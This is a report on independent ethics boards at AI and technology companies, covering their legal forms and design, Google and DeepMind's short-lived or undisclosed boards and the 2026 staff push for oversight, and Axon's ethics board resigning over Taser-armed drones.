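# Independent ethics boards inside AI companies

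## What an ethics board is and where it sits in a company

An ethics board is a group that a company sets up to promote its own ethical conduct. Research institutions have long had a similar body, the institutional review board, which checks proposed studies on human subjects. Among companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI), ethics boards have taken very different forms. Google announced an advisory council of eight people in 2019 and closed it a week later. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board on policing technology until most of its members resigned. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that rules on individual posts. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, do not use the name, but Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its directors, and OpenAI has a safety committee of directors. These are the strongest versions of the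 same idea, that someone other than management should have a say when commercial and public interests conflict.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition is broad enough to include a committee of employees. This report covers boards with at least some members from outside management.

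An ethics board is easily confused with the board of directors, which every company has and which legally governs it. An ethics board usually has no governing power, and what it can achieve depends on where it fits into the company's ordinary structure and processes.

### Shareholders, directors and managers

A company is governed at three levels. Shareholders elect the directors. The board of directors sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the chief executive and other senior officers. Those officers, the management, run the business from day to day. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the board either manages the business or directs those who do. According to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts, every US state has an equivalent rule. Shareholders can normally remove a director by majority vote, with or without a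 reason. They also vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but they cannot order the company to delay a product.

Nobody in this chain has to listen to an ethics board unless a contract or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) creates that duty. The certificate is more powerful than a contract because Delaware law allows it to transfer some of the directors' powers entirely to other people.

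Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with loyalty and care. They must advance the company's interests rather than their own and make decisions on adequate information. The State of Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way* treats the business judgment rule as central to this law. Under the rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no personal stake in it and make it carefully and in good faith.

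Fiduciary duty mostly does not stop directors from taking ethical advice that costs money, because the business judgment rule gives them wide discretion. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care, and a well-chosen ethics board would seem to qualify. But the business judgment rule equally protects directors who read the ethics board's advice, consider it and then reject it for commercial reasons.

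A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is one. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, lists its stated benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors still decide how to balance these interests, so the choice of directors matters a great deal.

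### Four legal forms

Ethics boards at AI companies take four legal forms. The forms differ most in who can dissolve the board and whether the company can legally ignore its decisions.

| Form | Example | Who can end it | Can its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council with no legal personality | Google's 2019 council; Axon's ethics board | The company, at will | No |
| Separate entity tied to the company by contract | Meta's Oversight Board | Its trustees; the company can also stop adding money | Yes, within an agreed scope, though the remedy for a breach is limited |
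| Trust holding special shares | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large enough majority of shareholders | Its votes for directors take effect in law; it has no say over products |
| Committee of the company's own directors | OpenAI's safety committee | The board of directors | Yes, as acts of the company itself |

An *advisory council* is the easiest kind of board to set up and the easiest to drop. It has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, sign a contract or sue in its own name. Legally, it is a group of people whom the company has agreed to consult. The company may disregard its decisions, which leaves only informal pressure. According to Schuett and colleagues, members can publish their view or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. These tactics work by embarrassing or inconveniencing the company, and they work best on one that worries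 about its reputation or its staff. In-house committees such as Microsoft's Aether, which advises the company's leadership on AI, are an even weaker check because management can disband them and employees who sit on them have careers to protect.

A *separate entity* gives the ethics board a legal existence of its own. Meta, then called Facebook, put money into a purpose trust, which holds money or shares for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. Business Law Today (2019) explained when the trust was created that Delaware allows such trusts to run without a time limit. The trust owns a limited liability company that contracts with the Oversight Board's members and employs its staff "separate from Facebook", according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019).

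Under the current trust agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2026), Meta cannot revoke the trust, though the trustees can end it if they conclude that it can no longer achieve its purpose. Meta still appoints the trustees, who need its consent to amend the agreement. It can also refuse further funding, so it could let the board run out of money even though it cannot abolish it.

An ethics board's decision is binding if the company has committed itself to carry it out, either by contract or in the board's charter, the document that sets out its task, powers, membership and procedure. In the trust agreement, Meta commits only that it "intends" to follow rulings on individual posts, which is weaker than a promise to comply. Schuett and colleagues point out that even an ethics board with a contract cannot force the company to act, and that the worst legal consequence for the company is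 contractual liability. A rich company may find that liability tolerable.

A *trust holding special shares* influences a company by electing directors. Delaware allows a company to create a class of shares whose holders elect one or more directors, and in general only those holders can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic gave such shares to a purpose trust. Its trustees choose most of the board, which chooses the chief executive, but they don't rule on AI models. A valid vote for a director takes effect by law, so the trustees' power doesn't depend on the company keeping a promise.

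Shareholders can still undo this kind of trust by amending its documents. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's trust as outside lawyers, described a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that would let a supermajority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A purpose trust also has no beneficiary who could sue if the trustees neglected their task. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic itself and certain large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce its trust, but they do not list the general public, which the trust is meant to benefit.

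A *committee of directors*, or board committee, is the most conventional of the four. The board of directors delegates a task to some of its own members, who can use nearly all of the board's powers to carry it out. The committee cannot change the bylaws or act on matters that legally require shareholder approval. A safety committee with the right mandate can stop a product launch, and its decision counts as the company's. Only directors can sit on the committee, so an outsider who joins must become a director and accept a fiduciary duty to the company. The board of directors can also narrow the committee's mandate.

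### Five design questions

Legal form is one of five choices that Schuett and colleagues say a company has to make. Their particular aim is to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI.

An ethics board could advise the board of directors on research priorities, partnerships or fundraising. It could review the release of AI models and the publication of research, help to assess specific risks, or examine how the company manages risk in general. It could also interpret the company's ethical principles or act as a contact point for whistleblowers. These tasks need quite different people. Reviewing risk management, for example, takes specialist skills and a lot of time, which a part-time panel of eminent outsiders may not have.

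The paper divides boards by legal structure into external boards, which are separate legal entities, and internal boards, whose members are employees. An advisory council of outsiders with no legal entity doesn't fit neatly into either category, which is one reason to classify boards by the four forms above instead. Still, as the paper notes, outsiders find it easier to oppose the company but harder to learn what is going on inside it.

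The question of who sits on the board covers appointment, removal, size, expertise, time and pay. Most boards in the paper's comparison had between ten and twenty members, though Google's council had eight and Meta's board had 22. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's board reportedly received six-figure sums. The first appointments matter most because a bad choice can cause the whole board to fail, as the protests over two members of Google's council showed.

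A company must choose how its ethics board makes decisions. It can require a simple or larger majority, set different quorums (the minimum number of members who must take part), and provide for regular or emergency meetings. A board that needs a very large majority will tend to do nothing, and a board that can meet only when the company asks will miss emergencies. The company must also settle whether the board's decisions are binding and whether it can override them. One suggestion in the paper is to let the board of directors overrule the ethics board only by a majority as large as the one the ethics board reached.

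An ethics board may need money, information and outside experts. Budgets run from almost nothing to the $20 million a year that the paper reports for Meta's board. Information is probably the harder problem, because a company can leave things out, hand them over late or bury them in long documents. The paper therefore advises boards to draw on several sources and cross-check them.

Schuett and colleagues describe an ethics board as an additional "layer of defense". They hold that it has no original role in corporate governance, because internal auditors, risk officers and directors already do, or should do, most of what it would do. They accept the duplication because the stakes are high and any one safeguard may fail. Their argument depends on the layers being separate. If a company's safety team works less thoroughly because it expects the ethics board to catch mistakes, the extra layer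 can leave the company worse protected, a risk they acknowledge. Even Anthropic's trust doesn't have an original role, since it has taken over part of the shareholders' old function of electing directors.

### Independence, conflicts of interest and ethics washing

Companies call these bodies independent, but independence covers at least five separate matters: who appoints the members, who pays them, who informs them, who can remove them, and who decides what they may publish. A board can do well on one and badly on another. Meta funds its Oversight Board in advance through a trust it cannot revoke, and Paolo Carozza reports in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding* that the money now lasts through 2028. This protects the board from short-term budget pressure, but Meta still picks the trustees and will decide whether to provide more money after 2028.

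Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as "an independent body" whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The company chose the first trustees, and trustees have since chosen their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

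Protection from removal and freedom to publish matter most for a board that can only advise. Schuett and colleagues argue that no one should be able to remove members because of the substance of their decisions. If a company can do that, members have a reason to hold back before any dispute begins. A board that needs permission to publish loses its main source of influence, since hardly anyone outside will know if the company goes against its advice. Even a board that passes all five tests of independence could lack power, because the company could still ignore its advice.

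A member has a conflict of interest when their money, career or ties could bias a judgment they are meant to make impartially. Even a scrupulously honest adviser has a conflict if they hold the company's shares. When most of a company's directors have a personal stake in a transaction, the business judgment rule may no longer protect them, and a court will generally require them to show that the deal was fair to the company. Members of an advisory council do not owe a director's duties merely by sitting on it, so any comparable protection against conflicts has to come from the council's own rules. The usual rule is recusal, which means that a member with a conflict withdraws from the decision.

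Critics of ethics boards often make a broader complaint: the company never meant to listen. Ethics washing is the use of ethical language or bodies for the sake of reputation, without any change in conduct. It is hard to prove because it depends partly on motive, and a sincere company can also end up with a useless board. A record of agreement between the board and the company doesn't settle much, since the board may have been persuasive or may never have asked the company to give up anything significant. Cases where the two wanted different things are more informative.

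## Google and DeepMind: an undisclosed board, a one-week council and a staff demand

Since 2014, Google and its AI lab DeepMind have promised or created three bodies to bring outside judgment to their AI work. One may have met only once, one lasted a little over two years, and one closed before its first meeting. In May 2026, unionising staff at DeepMind asked for another.

### The board that DeepMind's founders asked for

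Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson's 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843. Facebook had also wanted DeepMind, so the founders could ask for unusual terms. On the day the news broke, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Hassabis later told interviewers that Google had also agreed to keep DeepMind's work out of military and intelligence use.

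Very little about the board is public. Google did not mention it when announcing the purchase. The public learned of it through a leak, and senior people at DeepMind then confirmed that it existed. Three years after the sale, The Guardian reported that DeepMind had consistently refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met.

The rest comes from interviews and anonymous sources, and their accounts don't fit together well. Hodson gave the most specific version of the terms. One of his sources described an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that gave the ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind might build. Another said all three founders were on the board.

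If that is right, the founders had obtained something much stronger than an advisory council, because a contract would have limited what Google could do with a company it owned outright. But nobody has published the agreement, and its main power would have taken effect only once AGI existed. It would also have been awkward to enforce, because the people most likely to hold Google to it were the founders, who now worked for Google.

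Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes a 2015 meeting of a DeepMind safety board at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman both attended. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, that the two men used what they learned there against Hassabis. That December Musk helped to launch OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, and Hoffman was among its first backers. The passage gives Hassabis's view of events, while Musk has said that he started OpenAI because he didn't trust Google to take the dangers of AI seriously.

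On either account, DeepMind had shown its plans to people who were about to fund a competitor. Musk was an obvious choice for a safety board because he had invested in DeepMind before the sale and worried publicly about AI, but he had also tried to buy the company. A rule requiring members to declare competing interests might have kept him out, or at least given DeepMind a reason to withhold its research plans from him.

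This group does not seem to have met again, yet Hassabis still spoke of an ethics board the following year. In *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an MIT Technology Review article, he described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and said their names would probably come out "shortly", but they never did. It isn't clear whether this board was the SpaceX group with new members, the panel of founders that Hodson heard about, or something else. He also said DeepMind's engineers didn't yet need ethics advice when they planned experiments, which suggests the board had little to do.

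Secrecy did the most to weaken the undisclosed board. Even if a strong contract backed the board, outsiders could not tell whether Google broke it. They also do not know when the board ended, and letting it lapse did not hurt Google's reputation.

### The attempt to gain legal autonomy

The founders then tried to change who controlled DeepMind. Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, which seemed to offer a chance to turn DeepMind into a more independent business. Under the plan, as Suleyman recalls it in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), DeepMind would have become a "global interest company", with a fully independent board of trustees alongside the ordinary board of directors. The trustees would have done some of their work in public.

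The talks went on for years and failed, as Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). According to her sources, the founders had looked at legal structures used by nonprofit groups because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google called off the negotiations, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in spring 2021. Instead, a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

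The two accounts agree on the main point, that the founders sought a separate legal structure and did not get it. But Suleyman was a participant describing his own good intentions, Olson relied on anonymous sources, and neither produced a signed document.

The founders' bargaining position explains much of the outcome. In January 2014, two of the richest firms in the world wanted to buy their company. After the sale, Google held all the shares, paid DeepMind's large losses and could decline the founders' requests. Founders who want an independent board need to settle its membership and powers before they sell, while they can still refuse the deal. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. This put the lab at the centre of Google's commercial AI work and made a separation much harder to imagine.

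### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind was far more open about a panel it set up for its medical business. In 2015 it had begun work on Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to build and test the app. The journalist Hal Hodson revealed the scale of the transfer in New Scientist in April 2016, and critics asked why an app for one condition needed so much data about people who didn't have it.

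In July 2016 DeepMind announced a panel of nine independent reviewers. Julian Huppert, a former Liberal Democrat member of Parliament, chaired it. The panel also included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service. DeepMind chose the reviewers, who received no salary.

The panel had a small budget, about £50,000 in its first year, to spend on outside experts. It could question DeepMind Health's staff and examine its contracts and systems. It could not block a product or stop a contract, but it had the right to publish an annual report and did so twice.

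For the 2017 report, the panel hired a security firm to test DeepMind Health's systems. The firm found eleven vulnerabilities, none of them severe. The panel also criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear and told DeepMind to engage more with patients and the public. The report was published within days of a ruling by the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, that the Royal Free had broken the law in how it shared the records. The regulator used its power to demand changes from the hospital. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complicated the health service and its data rules were.

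The panel had less power than the regulator, but it did a different job. The Information Commissioner investigated whether the hospital had complied with data protection law, while the panel's reviewers could ask whether DeepMind's behaviour was sensible even where it was legal.

In their 2018 report, the reviewers warned that DeepMind Health could gain too much power over the hospitals that relied on it, since a hospital that had built its routines around one company's software would struggle to leave. They recommended open technical standards, which would let other firms' products work with the same data. They also asked how DeepMind meant to make money and how far DeepMind Health could stay independent of Google. DeepMind's managers could not settle the second question by themselves.

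Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google Health, a new division of the parent company. DeepMind said the panel had been set up for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended. Critics pointed out that DeepMind had promised never to connect patients' data to Google's accounts or services. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that none of it would move without their agreement.

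The hospitals had a stronger position than the reviewers because they had contracts and Google needed new ones. The reviewers had no contract that Google had to renegotiate and no vote on the transfer. When Google completed the transfer in September 2019, most of the hospitals had signed, but Yeovil District Hospital had not.

This panel has the best record of Google's outside bodies. It had named members, access, some money and a right to publish, and its reports contained criticism that DeepMind would probably have preferred to avoid. None of this protected it from a reorganisation. A company looks bad if it abolishes a panel for its criticism, but it can abolish the division that the panel reviews and give an ordinary business reason. There is no good evidence that Google moved Streams to get rid of the reviewers, but a charter could still have guarded against the problem, for example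 by giving the panel authority over the product wherever it moved within the company.

### The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles, including a list of uses that it would not pursue. On 26 March 2019 it announced a company-wide ethics board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to discuss hard questions under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

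The council had eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics
- William Burns, a former American diplomat
- De Kai, a researcher in machine translation
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of the drone company Trumbull Unmanned
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute

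Google planned four council meetings during 2019, starting in April, and promised to publish a summary of the discussions. The council could only give advice. Google did not say it would consult the members about particular products or explain decisions that went against their advice.

The main objection was to James. More than 2,000 Google employees signed an open letter calling for her removal because of her public statements against transgender rights and her organisation's positions on immigration and climate change. They argued that Google endorsed those views by appointing her, and that a council meant to protect people from biased technology should not include someone hostile to some of the people most exposed to it. The Maven protests had taken place only a year earlier, and critics objected to Gibbens because her company makes drones and has military connections.

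There was a case for the political variety Google had wanted on the council, because AI affects conservatives as well as liberals, and a panel whose members all agreed with Google's employees would be a poor test of the company's decisions. James complained in the Washington Post that her critics had attacked her instead of engaging with her ideas. Her opponents could reply that Google might have found a conservative with some expertise in AI.

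Acquisti resigned on 30 March, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Floridi stayed, but he called the choice of James a grave error and said he had asked Google to remove her. Bryson also stayed and defended her decision to take part. The members had never met as a council, so they had no chair and no agreed way to handle a dispute about one of their own, which left the decision to Google alone.

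On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google told Vox that it was ending the council and "going back to the drawing board". It said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Kelsey Piper, who reported the closure for Vox, thought the council had been badly designed regardless of who sat on it. She doubted unpaid advisers could understand everything Google was doing in AI from four meetings a year.

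Because the council never gave any advice, the episode is better evidence about first appointments than about whether Google would have followed outside advice. Google picked all eight people privately and announced them together, so objections could come only after the company had publicly committed itself to each name. Dropping James would have offended conservatives, and keeping her would have offended Google's own staff. Google avoided the choice by closing the council, which required no vote and broke no contract. Members with a fixed term and a charter would at least have had time to hold a first meeting. Axon's advisory board lasted much longer, and its members resigned rather than being dismissed.

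### Google's in-house councils

Google DeepMind now relies on internal committees. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. DeepMind has named its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its head of responsibility, Helen King, as the chairs. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from much more capable systems. DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities in new models, lets these councils review the plan for responding when a model nears a danger threshold.

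These councils can see models before release, and managers may listen to colleagues whose technical judgment they trust. Internal review can also stop projects. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) reports that Google withdrew from a $100 million competition to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Yet Google signed a much broader military agreement at about the same time. Senior executives can overrule an in-house council, and outsiders seldom learn what it recommended.

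Google also controls the rules that the councils apply. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, writes that Google quietly removed the pledge from its website. Google published a blog post that day, signed by Hassabis and the executive James Manyika, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security, but said little about the removal. No outside body had to approve the change, and the in-house councils now judge projects against principles that no longer include the pledge.

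DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was also moving the staff who do this work, a responsibility team of about 90 people, from DeepMind into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at finding risks in new models. The whistleblower group Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raised concerns about the team's access. Whether these fears are justified will depend on whether the team still sees models early and can report bad news to the people who build them.

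### The staff demand of May 2026

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. The agreement includes language discouraging mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. According to The Next Web, however, Google cannot see how the models are used on those networks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google "can't veto usage".

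In early May the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, two British unions, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of about 1,000 staff at DeepMind's London office. The staff behind the campaign made four demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and American militaries
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent ethics oversight body
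- a right for individuals to refuse work on moral grounds

Nolan makes clear that the 98% vote to unionise was among CWU members at DeepMind, not the whole staff, though some headlines attributed it to DeepMind's workers in general. The vote therefore can't show how much support the demands had in the office.

The proposal for an oversight body is still only an outline. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) mentions it in half a sentence and doesn't specify its membership, budget or powers. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the aim was "a seat at the table", perhaps in ethics reviews, decisions about deployment or even on Alphabet's board of directors. A staff member in an ethics review could be outvoted or ignored, while a director would vote on the company's strategy and have a fiduciary duty. After the earlier episodes, the staff would also have reason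 to ask who could dissolve the body and whether it could publish.

Google rejected voluntary recognition of the unions in a letter on 19 May. A spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) said the company had declined a request to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" but had offered to meet through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The quoted statement did not mention the ethics body. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the offer opened an extendable period of 20 working days for talks between the two sides. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

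Staff had not yet held the decisive vote by 1 December 2026. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 employees in London will soon take part in a union election. The organisers hope that more than half will vote and that most of those voters will be in favour.

Even if the unions win recognition, they may not get an ethics board. According to the employees who spoke to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that they can bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The company seems to have a good point about what the law can force it to discuss, because recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee normally covers only pay, hours and holidays. In its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, Unite asks for bargaining on just those subjects. Google could agree to more, but the unions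 would have to persuade it.

The staff's best argument is that DeepMind needs its researchers. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them, and staff have discussed "research strikes", stopping work on major improvements to products such as Gemini. This kind of pressure worked over Maven in 2018. It may be weaker now because military AI is a much larger business and many of Google's competitors have signed similar deals, which leaves researchers who quit over the Pentagon contract with fewer alternatives.

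An oversight body would also need staff who can speak to it. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military work, made public a clause in the company's employment contracts that bars employees from ever disparaging it. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported in November that staff were challenging the clause because it could silence warnings about AI risks. Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, and Steinhorn writes that it is now considering changing existing contracts too.

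## Axon: an advisory board that resigned after the company went against its vote

Axon's ethics board had no more legal power than Google's 2019 council, but it lasted four years, published three reports and left a detailed account of the dispute that ended it. It is probably the best-documented advisory board at any company that sells AI.

### How Axon built the board

Axon, an Arizona company, makes the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and uses electricity to make a person's muscles contract. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers. Axon is also the country's largest maker of police body cameras and runs a platform for storing digital evidence.

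In April 2018 Axon set up a board to advise it on AI in policing. It invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined. More than 40 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, told the new board in a letter that no safeguard could make real-time face recognition on body cameras acceptable. They also said the board would have no legitimacy unless it gave a central role to people from heavily policed communities, including survivors of mass incarceration.

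According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others for the board to ratify. By mid-2019 the board had 11 members, including lawyers, technologists and people with police backgrounds. Sources differ on whether it had 11, 12 or 13 members in later years. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that staffed the board, gives 12, which matches the number of votes in the board's last major decision.

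The full board met twice a year, usually for two days, and a smaller group held calls between meetings. A member who attended both meetings could earn $15,000 a year, a possible conflict of interest, though some members refused the money or gave it away. Axon also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, the centre that drafted agendas, did research and wrote the reports. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

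Members signed confidentiality agreements that covered products still in development. They could discuss a technology freely once Axon had made it public, but if Axon dropped it before then, they could not discuss it. In return they got good access, and the board said in its first report that Axon had never refused it information.

At its first meeting, the board drew up operating principles, written as commitments by Axon. The company promised to let the board discuss technologies with substantial ethical risks when Axon was "considering" them, and to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. Employees who thought Axon was breaking the principles could complain to a designated board member, but the principles set no penalty for a breach.

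### Advice that Axon took

The board spent much of its first year on face recognition, which some people wanted to add to body cameras. It examined three uses that seemed less controversial than most: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three were harder than expected. A driver might agree to a scan, for example, but people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer.

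The board concluded in its report that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with women than with men, and more with people of colour than with white people. The board wanted far greater accuracy, equal performance across groups and evidence of real benefits before it would reconsider. It also said that no police force should adopt face recognition without an open democratic process.

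Axon agreed the day the report came out. In a statement that Complex quoted, its founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". This was the board's best-known success, and the public promise probably made it harder for Axon to reverse the decision quietly. But the advice was fairly easy to follow. Axon had already told the board that nobody there was working on putting face matching into a product, and Smith's wording left the company free to return to it later.

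The board influenced smaller decisions too. Axon began training its employees about unconscious bias at the board's suggestion. When the company planned to enter the market for automated licence plate readers, the board called for regulation of the whole industry in its second report, and members later credited Axon with promoting such laws. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) adds that Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, but acknowledges that the company had rejected the board's advice on some other occasions.

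### Project ION

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan to develop a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the proposal.

Some board members thought uses such as crowd control and border patrol deserved no further discussion. The board first narrowed the question to what seemed the strongest case, in which an officer faces an armed person and would be in danger at close range. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually need to be closer than that to hit reliably, so they often use a gun instead. A Taser on a drone might save the person's life without putting the officer at risk.

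The board then designed the safest pilot programme it could, so that members would be voting on specific terms. Its main safeguards were:

- no lethal weapons, and a human decision behind every shot
- a lock on the weapon until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the rules
- approval by elected lawmakers before a police agency could use it
- an officer at the scene, with a view of the drone and the suspect where that was safe
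- an investigation and a public report after each use
- a way for Axon to disable the device if a customer misused it

Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. The evidence was mixed. One study of Chicago police found that overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in gun use, although incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found a 23% rise in how often officers used force, but more aggressive officers may have volunteered for Tasers first.

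In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The four in favour pointed out that American police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year. They thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk if it could substantially reduce that number.

The majority accepted that the drones might save lives but doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. Police agencies often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers who break them rarely pay damages themselves. The country has about 18,000 agencies, and a successful pilot would lead Axon to sell to many that were less careful. Axon could vet an agency but not everyone the agency employed. One study found that in an average year, Florida agencies employed just under 1,100 officers whom an agency in the state had previously fired.

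Most of these objections were about American policing, which Axon could not reform. Better engineering would not have persuaded the majority, so the company had to either shelve the idea for years or go against its board. The members understood that Axon might go ahead, which was one reason they had been so specific about the safeguards.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited more than an hour to confront him. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The drones would sit in schools and other public places, perhaps behind covers in the ceiling, and a remote operator would fly them using live cameras throughout the building.

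The board had briefly discussed school shootings but had never evaluated this use. Axon told members about the plan shortly before announcing it. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" Smith not to announce it without consulting the board.

The members had practical objections as well as ethical ones. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working, and a drone cannot open a door. Axon later suggested cutting holes in doors for the drones to fly through. Members also worried about the cameras, and had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Schools with surveillance systems often end up using them to punish pupils for minor offences.

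On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner", and the Policing Project stopped staffing the board. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned must have supported it. That fits the members' own account, in which they put much of the blame on Axon's failure to consult them.

Axon announced the same day that it was pausing the project. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith said he had meant to start a public conversation and regretted that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman replied, "What's the emergency?" He said Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product, so it had time to hear the board first.

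Smith also argued that the drone was still an idea and that the board would have had a say before it became a product. But under the operating principles, Axon had promised to consult the board about technologies it was still considering, not only before a launch, and by June it had publicly committed to developing the drone.

The remaining board soon disbanded. The nine former members and the Policing Project published their account of the vote in January 2023. Their confidentiality agreements still applied, so they used only product information that Axon had already made public. If Axon had worked on the drone in secret, they would have found it much harder to explain their objections.

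### What the resignations achieved

Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing Thinks It Can Prevent* (2022) credited the resignations with forcing Axon to reconsider. The timing supports this, since an eight-to-four vote and private pleading had not stopped the company, but it backed down on the day most of its board resigned. Others also criticised the plan, so the resignations may not deserve all the credit.

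The pause did not end the project. By January 2023 Smith was trying to persuade teachers, policymakers and the public to accept armed drones. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September a spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale.

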